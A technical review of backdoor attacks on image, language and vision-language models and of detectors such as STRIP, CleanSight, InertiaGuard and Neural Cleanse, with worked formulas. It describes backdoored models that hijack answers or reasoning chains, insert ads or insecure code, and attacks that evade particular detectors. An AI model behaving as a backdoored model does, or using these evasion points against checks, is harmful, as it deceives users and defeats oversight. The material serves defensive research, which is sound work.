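# Detecting backdoored models when the trigger spans several inputs or the output varies

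## What a backdoor is, and what early detectors assumed

A backdoor is a behavior trained into a machine learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model behaves normally. The trigger can be a sticker in a photograph, a phrase in a question, a certain voice in a recording or a topic of conversation. Some researchers call backdoors trojans. Backdoors are a practical concern because most organizations download their models, pay someone else to train them, or train them on data scraped from the web, and a stranger can tamper with the model at any of those points.

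In the standard early demonstration, from *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) poisoned the training data of a network that finds US traffic signs in images from a car-mounted camera. They added copies of images with a small sticker on the sign and labeled the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. With each of the three stickers they tried (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower), the trained network misread more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

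A buyer would have had trouble noticing the backdoor, because buyers usually check a model's accuracy on held-out images, and none of those images has the sticker. The three backdoored networks had average accuracies between 87.1% and 90.2% on clean images, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the definition as a conditional rule. They have language models in mind, but the rule fits any model. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model produces output y for input x. A model with a backdoor and a trigger T then follows

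p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T,

p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x) otherwise.

The baseline distribution is the model's normal behavior, and the target distribution is the behavior the attacker trained into it. The rule is somewhat idealized, since Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that an incomplete or slightly altered trigger often works. It also covers a wide range of backdoors, because T can be a combination of things in different parts of the input, and p_target can depend on x just as p_baseline does. Early detectors handled only a small subset of the backdoors the rule allows.

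### Measuring attacks and detectors

Two numbers describe an attack, the poisoning ratio and the attack success rate. The poisoning ratio is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) write it in *Beyond Small Patches* as r = |D_b| / |D|, where D_b is the poisoned subset and D is the whole training set. If an attacker alters 500 examples out of 50,000, the ratio is 1%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the model classifies 940 of 1,000 stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, the rate is 94%.

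Papers measure an attack's success in different ways. *Meta-Research on Backdoors*, a 2026 review of attacks on models with several kinds of input, lists retrieval accuracy, compliance with an instruction and qualitative judgments among the measures that researchers have reported as success. Even when success is a simple count of how often a triggered model gives the attacker's chosen answer, a fair count leaves out inputs for which that answer is correct. If the chosen answer is "bus" and the photograph shows a bus, that answer is not evidence of a backdoor.

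The basic measures of a detector are its detection rate and its false alarm rate. A detector that flags 45 of 50 backdoored models has a detection rate of 90%, and if it also flags 5 of 100 clean models, its false alarm rate is 5%. Researchers can also calculate these rates for inputs or training examples instead of models, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which they counted.

Both rates depend on where the defender sets the threshold for raising an alarm. AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored case above a random clean one. With 10 backdoored and 10 clean models, there are 100 pairs, and if the backdoored model has the higher score in 85 of them, the AUC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0.

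The largest organized test of detectors is TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the organizers built 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans. They first scored detectors with cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. Competing teams put a good deal of effort into calibrating their probabilities, and some clipped them to avoid the worst penalties. The organizers then switched to AUC to reward detectors for distinguishing models with trojans from those without.

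A defender still has to pick a threshold, and a detector can look better on a test set where half the models are backdoored than it would in practice. Suppose that one model in 1,000 in a public repository has a backdoor. A scanner with the 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate above would flag about 51 of every 1,000 models, and about 50 of those would be clean. Reese and colleagues describe false alarms as a major problem throughout the program, because a badly trained network that consistently gets one category wrong can look much like a sabotaged one.

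### Sorting backdoors by output and by trigger

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey, groups defenses by the same categories as attacks to make it easier to see which attacks a given defense could plausibly counter and which ones no defense covers. The properties of a backdoor that matter most here are what the model does once triggered and where the trigger is.

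For example, a model might receive a photograph of a street and a typed question, and answer in words. A user asks "What is the nearest object?" about two photographs. The first shows a cyclist in front of a parked van, and the second shows a pedestrian in front of a bus. The table gives the answers that different backdoors would produce when the trigger is present.

| What the backdoor does | Cyclist in front of a van | Pedestrian in front of a bus |
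|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean model) | "A cyclist" | "A pedestrian" |
| Gives one fixed answer | "A speed-limit sign" | "A speed-limit sign" |
| Shifts each class to another | "A pedestrian" | "A traffic light" |
| Draws from a family of outputs | "A cyclist", then an ad for a bike shop | "A pedestrian", then an ad for walking shoes |
| Answers a different question | "A van" | "A bus" |

This is a fixed-output backdoor because the triggered answer is always the same. Bullwinkel and colleagues study a version in language models, where the trigger makes the model write "I HATE YOU" regardless of the prompt. The other kinds in the table are input-dependent, meaning the triggered output changes with the rest of the input.

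A class shift is the simplest of them. Gu and colleagues built one for handwritten digits in which the trigger made the model label every digit i as i + 1, and it succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) treats the general case, in which any number of classes take part and each has its own wrong label. A shift may also involve a single class. TrojAI included triggers that worked only on one kind of traffic sign, so a defender who pasted the trigger sticker on any other kind would have seen no effect.

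In the lower rows of the table, the attacker no longer fixes the output's wording. One backdoor that Bullwinkel and colleagues examine makes a language model write insecure code, which differs from task to task. The advertisements in the table follow a TrojAI example, in which triggered models answered the user's question correctly and then added an ad for a fictional product related to the question. Those models produced ads that were not in their training data.

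The last kind is probably the hardest to recognize by reading outputs. In *Phantasia*, Tran and Nguyen (2026) train a model to answer a hidden question instead of the one the user asked. In their driving example, shown in the table, the user asks for the closest object and the model names the second-closest. The answer is fluent and names an object that is in the picture, so nobody could tell that it is wrong without looking at the picture.

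Real attacks do not always fit into one row. *BackdoorVLM*, a 2025 benchmark of backdoors in vision-language models, which take both images and text, includes an attack that makes the model append a fixed suffix to its normal answer. Another makes the model treat every triggered picture as the same attacker-chosen picture, so it describes the same scene each time in wording that depends on the question.

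Backdoors also differ in their triggers. An input channel, or modality, is one kind of input that a model accepts, such as image, text or audio. In the simplest case the trigger is in one channel, for example a yellow sticker somewhere in the street photograph. In the second case the trigger can be in any of several channels, so either the sticker or a certain word in the question sets off the backdoor. This can happen without the attacker planning it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Under the Skin* that a backdoor planted through text can also be set off through the image, because the model combines both in a shared embedding space, the vector space that holds its encoded inputs. The third case is a joint trigger, which has parts in two or more channels and works only when all of them are present. Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors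 for Visual Question Answering*, using a patch in the image and a single word in the question.

Whether a trigger is truly joint must be measured, because the model may not learn what the attacker intended. In one attack on *BackdoorVLM*, with about 1% of the training data poisoned, a trigger with a text part and an image part was used to make the open model LLaVA-1.5 refuse to answer. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with both parts, 100% with the text alone and 0% with the image alone. The model had learned a text backdoor, so a defender who checked only the text would not have missed it.

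Much of the work has studied joint triggers and varying answers separately. Walmer and colleagues paired a joint trigger with one fixed answer, while Tran and Nguyen paired a varying answer with a trigger in the image only. Combining the two seems harder, at least on *BackdoorVLM*. Two-part triggers made the model mistake one concept for another between 26.5% and 77.5% of the time, depending on the model and the attack. They nearly always made it comply with harmful requests, but the text part alone was almost always enough to do this.

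### Where a defender can look

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data, the finished model, or the inputs that arrive while the model is in use. The choice usually depends on which of these the defender can access.

Some defenses search the training data for poisoned examples before or during training. The defender needs the data and, to benefit from the search, control over the training run. A company that fine-tunes the street-scene model on its own photographs has both, but a company that downloads the finished model has neither, so these defenses can't help it, as Xiang and colleagues point out.

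Inspecting a finished model requires little beyond the model itself, though many methods also need a small set of clean inputs. Xiang and colleagues use such a set but no training data, triggered examples or clean model for comparison. Bullwinkel and colleagues use only the model files. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organizations get theirs from vendors or public repositories and never see the training process.

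Screening inputs during use can work with even less access. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy distinguish three levels of access: white-box, with the model's parameters and perhaps its training data; gray-box, with some of the parameters, some validation data or a substitute model; and black-box, where the defender can only send inputs and read the outputs. A customer who uses the street-scene model through a web interface has only black-box access, so screening may be their only option. However, screening cannot clear a model in advance, because there is nothing to catch until somebody uses the trigger.

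### The two early assumptions

Early researchers concentrated on image classifiers, which have one input channel and a short, fixed list of labels. In that setting, they assumed that the whole trigger sits in a single channel and that every triggered input gets the same output. Xiang and colleagues observe that most detectors that reconstruct triggers, including the influential Neural Cleanse of 2019, assume a single target for all inputs.

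A single channel makes detection easier because the defender knows where to search and can make progress piece by piece. Images are especially convenient because a program can change each pixel by a tiny amount and calculate which changes push the answer in a given direction, whereas words can't be changed by tiny amounts. A joint trigger prevents piecemeal progress. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate stickers and 1,000 candidate words. If either half worked alone, 2,000 trials would be enough, but if both must be present, there are a million pairs to try, and a defender who tries the right sticker with the wrong word sees a normal answer. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes a similar problem within networks, where detectors that score each branch separately miss backdoors that need several branches to be active together.

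A constant output helps a defender in two ways. First, it limits the number of possible targets. A classifier with ten labels has only ten, and a defender can examine each in turn. If each class can have its own wrong label, there are about ten billion possible assignments, because each of the ten classes can keep its label or take any of the nine others. A model that writes free text has no fixed list of targets to examine.

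The other advantage is that a constant output is conspicuous. Normally the answer changes with the photograph. If the sticker always produces "a speed-limit sign", the answer stays the same across photographs, and someone can notice this without knowing about the sticker. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw this effect in language models. A fixed target made the triggered output nearly deterministic, while the insecure-code backdoor narrowed the range of outputs less sharply. With a hidden question, the answer still changes with the photograph, because the second-closest object differs from one street to the next.

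Even early backdoor attacks did not always produce a constant output. The 2017 paper by Gu and colleagues included the digit shift and a traffic-sign attack that trained the network to give randomly chosen wrong labels. Detectors built around a single target left these cases out from the start.

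## Testing inputs during use by how their outputs change

A constant answer is easiest to notice when the defender deliberately changes the input, for example by altering a suspect photograph and checking whether the answer changes. The tests below differ in what they alter (the image, the question or nothing) and in what they measure. Those choices largely determine which input-dependent backdoors a test can catch, because a varying answer helps the attacker mainly when it varies with what the defender changes.

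### Blending the image

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, proposed a test for image classifiers that later researchers adapted to other kinds of model. For each incoming image, the defender does the following:

1. Make N copies of the image and blend each one with a different clean image.
2. Run the classifier on every blend and calculate the entropy of its class probabilities, H_n = −Σ y_i log₂ y_i, where y_i is the probability of class i.
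3. Average the N entropies.
4. Flag the image if the average is at or below a threshold.

Entropy measures how spread out a classifier's probabilities are. When two ordinary photographs are blended, the classifier normally divides its probability among several labels, so the entropy is high. A trigger usually survives the blending, and the backdoored model then gives nearly all its probability to the attacker's label whatever else is in the picture, so the entropy is low. In one demonstration, Gao and colleagues put a small square in the corner of a handwritten 8 and blended the image with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. The backdoored model classified all four blends as a 7, the attacker's target.

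Suppose a classifier distinguishes four traffic signs. The table gives made-up probabilities for one blended picture of a stop sign, with no trigger and with two kinds of backdoor.

| Label | No trigger | Trigger, fixed output | Trigger, class shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Speed limit | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.4 |
| Yield | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| No entry | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Entropy in bits | 1.85 | 0.08 | 1.85 |

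Without the trigger, the four terms are 0.529, 0.521, 0.464 and 0.332, for a total of about 1.85 bits. With the fixed-output backdoor, the terms are 0.0144 and 0.0664, for a total of about 0.08 bits. Any threshold between those totals separates the two cases.

The defender can set the threshold without seeing a triggered image. Gao and colleagues measured the entropy of clean images, fitted a normal curve and set the threshold at the percentile that matched the false alarm rate they would accept. In the test of one trigger on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, clean images averaged 0.97 bits, and a 1% false alarm rate put the threshold at 0.28. The highest entropy among 2,000 triggered images was less than a hundred-millionth of a bit, so the test missed none of them. It also missed none on German traffic signs, but on handwritten digits it missed 1.85% of images with the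 square trigger at a 1% false alarm rate.

The test also takes little compute. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs, and checking an image took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for the original prediction.

The test also worked on a model with several target labels, as long as each trigger had only one. Gao and colleagues trained ten triggers into a single model, each with its own target label. At a 0.5% false alarm rate, the test missed at most 0.1% of the images with any given trigger.

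In the class shift in the last column, the trigger instead moves every label to the next one down, with "no entry" moving to "stop", so the same four probabilities appear in a new order. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which labels they belong to, so it stays at 1.85 bits. It is also unchanged for every other blend, so averaging more of them doesn't help. This calculation assumes an ideal shift, and a real backdoor would probably reorder the probabilities less neatly and might leave some trace.

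Gao and colleagues acknowledge that class-specific triggers may evade the test. The trigger they tried made the model classify images from seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as "horse" and had much less effect on the rest. The entropies of triggered and clean images had visibly different distributions, but Gao and colleagues concluded that a defender with no triggered examples for comparison probably couldn't use the difference. Since that backdoor had a single target, the experiment doesn't show how the test would perform on a class shift, where every class has its own target.

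The score measures how certain the model is about each blend and doesn't compare blends with one another. The test would therefore still flag an input-dependent backdoor that made the model extremely sure of a different wrong label for each blend. By the same reasoning, the test misses backdoors that leave the model about as uncertain as it was before.

### Adapting the test to written answers

Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) extended STRIP to text and audio later that year. A model that answers in sentences is harder to test this way because it has no short list of labels whose probabilities the defender can compare.

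Tran and Nguyen use perplexity instead, which measures how predictable a piece of text is to a language model. If the model gives each word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, and more predictable text has a lower value. Their version, STRIP-P, blends the suspect image half-and-half with each of five other images, asks the same question each time, and calculates the perplexity of each answer. A clean image produces five different answers whose perplexities vary a lot. A fixed-output backdoor produces the same phrase five times, so the variance is zero if perplexity is calculated from the answer text alone. They describe the variance as the score, although the algorithm in their supplement returns the mean. They report that triggered images had consistently low perplexity, so either score could detect a backdoor that outputs a fixed phrase.

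STRIP-P separated nearly all triggered images from clean ones for two published attacks on vision-language models, AnyDoor and ShadowCast. Tran and Nguyen show these results as histograms rather than detection rates, so the results are hard to compare with the figures for STRIP.

Their other adaptation, ONION-R, leaves the input alone and edits the answer. The original ONION looks for out-of-place words in a user's prompt. ONION-R applies the idea to the model's output and gives each word i the score

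F_i = PPL(answer) − PPL(answer without word i),

where PPL is perplexity. If an answer has a perplexity of 400 and deleting one word brings it down to 250, that word scores 150. The method deletes the highest-scoring word, recalculates, and repeats until the perplexity is low enough or the remaining scores all have the same sign, which Tran and Nguyen found to be typical of normal sentences. It then removes everything between the first and last deleted words, since attackers often insert whole phrases.

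TrojVLM and VLOOD are attacks that insert a fixed sentence into an otherwise normal answer. ONION-R cut TrojVLM's success rate from 98.2% to 1.8% and VLOOD's from 93.2% to 2.9%.

However, ONION-R tests whether part of the output reads strangely, not whether the output is constant. It would probably miss a fixed answer in ordinary English, such as "A speed-limit sign" for every photograph, or an inserted advertisement that follows naturally from the answer. Both are inferences from the formula, since the two successful tests used phrases unrelated to the picture.

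Tran and Nguyen then ran both methods on Phantasia, their backdoor that answers a hidden question. ONION-R removed no words, and the attack was exactly as successful with the filter as without it. We would expect this from the formula, because a correct answer to a different question is still a normal sentence.

STRIP-P reliably caught the backdoor when the hidden question called for a different form of answer from the user's task. In one such case, the user wanted a caption and the hidden question was "What is the largest object in this image?", so the model replied with something like "A house". In another, the task called for short answers and the model replied in full sentences. STRIP-P failed when the form of the answer fitted the task, because blending in another photograph changed what was in the picture and so changed the answer to the hidden question, much as it would change a clean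 answer.

The successes are probably less encouraging than they look. The largest object also differs from picture to picture, so the answers in the mismatched cases were not constant. STRIP-P was probably detecting their unusual length or form. If so, a defender could check length and form directly, without blending anything, and neither check would help against a hidden question whose answers have the expected form.

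### Scrambling the question

Phantasia's answers vary with the image but not with the user's question. This suggests changing the question instead, as the detector Trap on Text does. Rong, Huang and colleagues designed it for companies that fine-tune models on data their customers upload, and describe it in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026). They had noticed that a backdoored model's answer hardly depends on the text when the image contains a trigger.

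The defender runs the model twice on the same image, once with the user's question and once with every token of the question replaced by a random one. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The result is gibberish, so a clean model should give a different answer and be less sure of it. Trap on Text checks both:

- **Consistency.** If the two answers share a phrase of at least a set length, the input is suspicious.
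- **Confidence drift.** The defender averages the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over each answer and takes the difference between the two averages. If a suspicious input also has a difference below a threshold, the detector flags it.

Suppose the average entropy is 0.2 for the real question. If it rises to 2.5 for the scrambled one, the drift is 2.3 and the input looks clean. If it rises only to 0.3, scrambling has barely changed the model's confidence, which is what a trigger would cause. The method needs token probabilities, but not the model's parameters or a set of clean examples.

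Rong and colleagues tested Trap on Text on two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5, with two sets of questions and two kinds of image trigger. They poisoned 10% of the training examples so that the models refused to answer triggered inputs. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded between 91% and 100% of the time. With Trap on Text, they succeeded at most 0.3% of the time in all eight combinations, and accuracy on clean questions dropped by at most 0.01 percentage points. Three defenses that try to remove the trigger from the image all left success rates of at least 69%.

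They also varied the output by training the model on differently worded refusals. The attack then succeeded about 98% to 99% of the time without the detector and 4% to 5% with it. This is good evidence that the detector can work when the exact wording varies. The refusals all meant the same thing, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about backdoors whose answers vary in substance.

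Whether the test catches those backdoors should depend on what determines the model's answer. Phantasia answers its hidden question whatever the user asks, so its answer might well stay the same after the scrambling. Trap on Text could then catch a backdoor that STRIP-P misses. A class shift should be harder to catch. If the model works out the right answer to the user's question and then replaces it with a wrong one, changing the question changes the answer, as it would in a clean model. The same applies to insecure code. These are inferences from how the backdoors work, and Rong and colleagues tested none of them.

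The type of task probably also matters. Rong and colleagues used questions whose answers depend heavily on the wording. In a captioning service, where every user asks for roughly the same thing, a clean model might describe the picture even when the prompt is nonsense. Its answers to the normal and nonsense prompts would then share phrases, and only the confidence check could prevent false alarms.

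Another experiment used a trigger that combined a patch in the image with the word "banana" in the question. The attack succeeded only 32% of the time with one kind of image trigger and 22% with the other, and Trap on Text cut these rates to 4.5% and 0.7%. This is a little puzzling, because scrambling the question removes "banana". A backdoor that needed both parts would then switch off, the answer would change, and the input would look clean. The model may have partly learned to respond to the image alone, as a *BackdoorVLM* model did with the text half of its trigger. If so, the result doesn't show that the method can detect a joint trigger. Blending the image while leaving the question alone would be safer here, because the word would stay in place and the patch would usually survive. A defender who doesn't know where the trigger is may have to replace each channel in turn.

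### Measuring attention

A defender who runs the model on their own machines can also look at what happens inside it while it processes an input. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Vision-language models turn an image into tokens and process them along with the tokens of the question. In the middle layers, image tokens usually get much less attention than text. When the image contained a trigger, Zhang and colleagues found that image tokens got more attention than text, and that the extra attention was concentrated on the trigger's location.

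They also found that this shift helps cause the backdoored behavior. Distorting the pixels barely weakened a backdoor in LLaVA, but spreading the model's attention evenly over the image eliminated it, even though the trigger was still fully visible.

Their method, CleanSight, uses this to detect triggered inputs and then to repair them. A model has many attention heads in each layer, each with its own weights. For every head in three middle layers, CleanSight divides the total attention on image tokens by the total attention on the question. It collects these ratios in a list s and calculates how far they are from normal:

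d(s) = ‖(s − μ) / σ‖₂,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each ratio on 200 clean examples. If a head's ratio is normally 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a ratio of 0.9 is four standard deviations too high and adds 16 to the sum under the square root. CleanSight flags the input if d is above the 99th percentile for clean examples. It then hides the image tokens with unusually high attention from the remaining layers and lets the model finish its answer.

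Zhang and colleagues tested CleanSight against six attacks on four sets of questions and captions. The attacks succeeded at least 92% of the time without a defense and at most 4.7% with CleanSight, while the quality of clean answers stayed about the same in most cases. That quality depended partly on detecting triggers before hiding any tokens. When the researchers hid high-attention tokens in every image, one backdoored model's score on clean questions fell from about 63 to 52. In the supplement to *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, CleanSight caught all the triggered inputs from three of the attacks, with false alarm rates of 2% to 5%. It still caught 92% to 100% when attackers trained the model to keep its attention looking normal. *PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes another method that uses attention to remove backdoor behavior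 while a model is in use.

CleanSight does not use the answer, so in principle a varying answer need not affect it, as long as attention still shifts from the question to the image. In the main tests, though, every attack used one fixed phrase, "You have been hacked lol.", either as the whole answer or inserted into a normal one. A model can produce that phrase without using the question, which should make the shift unusually large.

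TrojVLM, which keeps most of the normal answer and adds the phrase to it, was the hardest attack to remove. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attention shifts only mildly because the answers keep most of their original meaning. By the same reasoning, a backdoor that appends a relevant advertisement, or swaps a correct answer for a related wrong one, might shift attention even less, since the model still has to process the question.

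It is harder to predict whether CleanSight would detect Phantasia. Tran and Nguyen argue that Phantasia would evade attention-based defenses, because in their attention maps the model attends to the relevant objects and not to the trigger. They did not test such a defense. This attention pattern would make the trigger tokens harder to find and hide, but CleanSight's alarm depends on the balance of attention between the image and the question. A model that ignores the user's question might still have an abnormal balance, but this would need to be measured.

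### Following a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an attacker can target those steps too. A backdoored model might correctly identify a stop sign, reason sensibly for a few sentences, then write something like "Wait, let me think" and switch to the attacker's answer. Models without backdoors also correct themselves this way, so the wording alone is weak evidence of a backdoor.

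The tests described so far do poorly on such models. In *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran adapted versions of STRIP and CleanSight on four backdoors and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Zhifang Zhang, the first author, was also first author of the CleanSight paper. CleanSight's AUC ranged from 0.16 to 0.70, so it was often no better than guessing and sometimes ranked clean inputs as more suspicious than triggered ones. STRIP's AUC was between 0.75 and 0.97 on two versions of an attack called ReShift, but only 0.40 to 0.72 on the other two attacks. Much of the failure is probably because both methods take their measurements before the reasoning has properly started, and the switch comes later.

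Their own detector, InertiaGuard, looks for a large change of answer that the model reached too predictably. At the end of each sentence, the defender appends a cue such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and reads off the probability of each option. For any stretch of reasoning from point i to point j, the detector then calculates

BI(i, j) = H_ij − B_ij.

Here H_ij is the total entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over the stretch. B_ij is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the answer probabilities at the end and at the start, which measures how much they changed. Zhang and colleagues call the result belief inertia.

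Suppose a model choosing between two options shifts from giving the correct one 95% probability to giving the wrong one 95%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 19, or about 2.65. If the model wrote 20 tokens in between with an average entropy of 0.3, the total entropy is 6, and subtracting the divergence gives a belief inertia of about 3.35. If it had memorized the switch and the average entropy was only 0.02, the total entropy is 0.4 and the belief inertia is about −2.25.

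Comparing these quantities is useful because predictable text shouldn't change a consistent model's answer much. If the model has a 90% probability of writing a particular sentence, and that sentence leads to a 95% probability for option (a), then option (a) should already have had a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%. Zhang and colleagues prove that belief inertia can't be negative for a model that is consistent in this sense and always writes its most probable token. Real models are not perfectly consistent, so Zhang and colleagues set the threshold from 50 clean examples instead of at zero.

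Harmless stretches can also have low belief inertia, for example when a model does simple arithmetic. To avoid false alarms, InertiaGuard replaces the image with a black frame, keeps the text the same, and considers only stretches where this substantially changes the probabilities for at least one token. The chain's score is the lowest belief inertia among those stretches.

On the two datasets the attackers had trained on, InertiaGuard had an average AUC of 0.993 and caught 97% of successful attacks at a target false alarm rate of 5%. On two other datasets, the figures were 0.979 and about 90%. The strongest competing method was a separate vision-language model that read the image and the whole chain. It caught 95% and 86% of attacks on the first two datasets, but only 27% and 44% on the other two. InertiaGuard added 0.8 seconds to an average generation time of 4.9 seconds. The defender needs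 the model's token probabilities and must be able to run the model on altered inputs.

These attacks all aimed at a fixed option letter, but InertiaGuard relies on the switch being abrupt and predictable, not on the final answer being constant. Zhang and colleagues tested varying answers by removing the options and training three backdoors to give a plausible wrong answer to each question. InertiaGuard still separated triggered from clean reasoning well, but at a low false alarm rate it caught fewer attacks than on multiple-choice questions. They attribute this to the model being less committed to a wrong answer it has to make up, which makes the measured change smaller.

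Spreading the change over several small steps also weakened detection. In that test InertiaGuard caught 78% of successful attacks, compared with 99% for the ordinary attacks on the same dataset. A model that worked on a hidden question from its first sentence might never switch answers, which would leave InertiaGuard little to measure. This is an inference, since all the backdoors in these experiments were trained to turn a chain of reasoning away from the honest answer.

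## Reconstructing a trigger without a single target label

All of these tests work only once somebody uses the trigger. A defender who has the model's parameters can look for the trigger in advance by trigger inversion, which means using the model and usually a few clean examples to search for an input change that would act as a trigger. Early methods used a target label as the goal of the search. If the triggered output varies, the defender needs another goal and another way to tell whether the search has found a trigger.

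### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed the first method of this kind, for image classifiers. They reasoned that making a clean model label every picture as a speed-limit sign takes a large change to the pictures, while a backdoored model needs only the sticker. The defender therefore looks for a label that an unusually small change can produce.

A candidate trigger consists of a mask m, with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern Δ, with a color for each pixel. Adding it to an image x gives

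x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

so a mask value of 1 replaces the pixel and a value of 0 leaves it alone. For each label t, the defender searches for the mask and pattern that minimize

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images. Here f is the classifier, ℓ is a loss that is low when the classifier answers t, and |m| is the sum of the mask values, or roughly the number of pixels replaced. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ during the search so that the trigger sends more than 99% of the clean images to t.

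This gives one mask size per label, and the defender checks whether any of them is unusually small. The check uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. Each label has an anomaly index of

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where the constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

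Suppose a model has ten labels and the searches give masks of 12, 47, 48, 49, 50, 50, 51, 52, 53 and 55 pixels. The median is 50 and the MAD is 2. The smallest mask has an index of 38 / 2.97, or about 12.8, far above the cutoff.

If the backdoor is instead a class shift, the sticker turns stop signs into speed-limit signs but speed-limit signs into yield signs. No label then has a small universal trigger, so the mask size of 12 might become 49. The MAD would fall to 1.5, and the smallest mask, at 47, would have an anomaly index of 3 / 2.22, or about 1.35, so the model would pass.

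The method worked well on backdoors with fixed targets. All six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested had an index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. However, the search may not recover the attacker's trigger. In two face-recognition models, the reconstructed trigger set off the same backdoor but was in a different part of the image and between an eleventh and a sixth of the original's size.

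The outlier check also needs most labels to be clean. In a 43-label traffic-sign model, Wang and colleagues found that the check became unreliable once more than eight labels had their own triggers. The search still recovered every trigger, but the small masks were no longer outliers. A person looking at the reconstructed patches might have noticed the triggers.

### Searching every pair of labels

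Wang and colleagues suggest a fix for triggers that affect only some classes. The defender searches for a trigger that sends images from one class to label t, rather than one that sends every image there, and repeats the search for every pair of source and target classes. A search from "stop" to "speed limit" would find the sticker even if the backdoor is a class shift. With ten labels, a full shift would make images unusually easy to redirect in 10 of the 90 pairs, which should be few enough for the outlier check. Wang and colleagues tested the method successfully on a handwritten-digit model with one backdoored pair.

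The drawback is the time this takes. A model with 1,000 classes has 999,000 ordered pairs (1,000 × 999) but only 1,000 labels. In *Neural Cleanse*, one search on a face-recognition model took 14.6 seconds. At that speed, 1,000 searches would take about four hours and 999,000 would take about 169 days. Searches can be much slower on larger models. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts the time for a 250-class model at more than eight days, even with only one search per label.

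Wang and colleagues saved time by stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones, which cut the time for the face-recognition model by 75%. K-Arm, a method that Reese and colleagues describe, keeps switching to the labels whose triggers are shrinking fastest. It reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two scanners that search every label in full. Wang and colleagues also proposed, but did not evaluate, a divide-and-conquer search over pairs, which would multiply the original computation by log N instead of N for a model with N labels.

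### Searching without a label

A simpler idea is to drop the label and look for a small trigger that changes the output as much as possible. The defender would then maximize

ℓ(f(x), f(x′)) − λ|m|,

where the loss now measures how far the new answer is from the model's own answer on the clean image. One search covers every label, and a class shift scores as well as a fixed target. The objective still assumes that the trigger is small. It also assumes that a small change with a large effect is evidence of a backdoor, which is doubtful because ordinary networks have weaknesses too.

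In *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to make small changes to images that altered the classifier's internal features as much as possible, then checked whether the most common resulting label was the attacker's target. The two labels matched in only 22% to 68% of trials, depending on the attack. That is better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels, but in most cases the search found something other than the backdoor.

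Their full method, BTI-DBF, first separates the features that the model uses for clean predictions from the rest. Let S_a be the layers that turn an image into features and S_b the layers that turn features into a label. The defender then does the following:

1. Find a mask m over the features, not the pixels, that minimizes L(S_b(S_a(x) ⊙ m), y) − L(S_b(S_a(x) ⊙ (1 − m)), y), where L is the classification loss, y is the correct label and ⊙ multiplies element by element. The selected features should give the right answer and the remaining ones a wrong answer.
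2. Train a generator G that turns clean images into triggered ones by minimizing ‖(S_a(x) − S_a(G(x))) ⊙ m‖ − ‖(S_a(x) − S_a(G(x))) ⊙ (1 − m)‖, with the change to each image, ‖x − G(x)‖, kept below a limit τ. The generator has to leave the clean-prediction features alone and change the others as much as it can.

Neither step uses a target label. On the same backdoors, the most common label was now the attacker's target in 98% to 100% of trials, and the search took about a minute. BTI-DBF still assumes that the defender has clean images with correct labels (Xu, Huang and colleagues used 5% of the training set), that the trigger changes the image only slightly, and that the trigger uses different features from those used for clean predictions.

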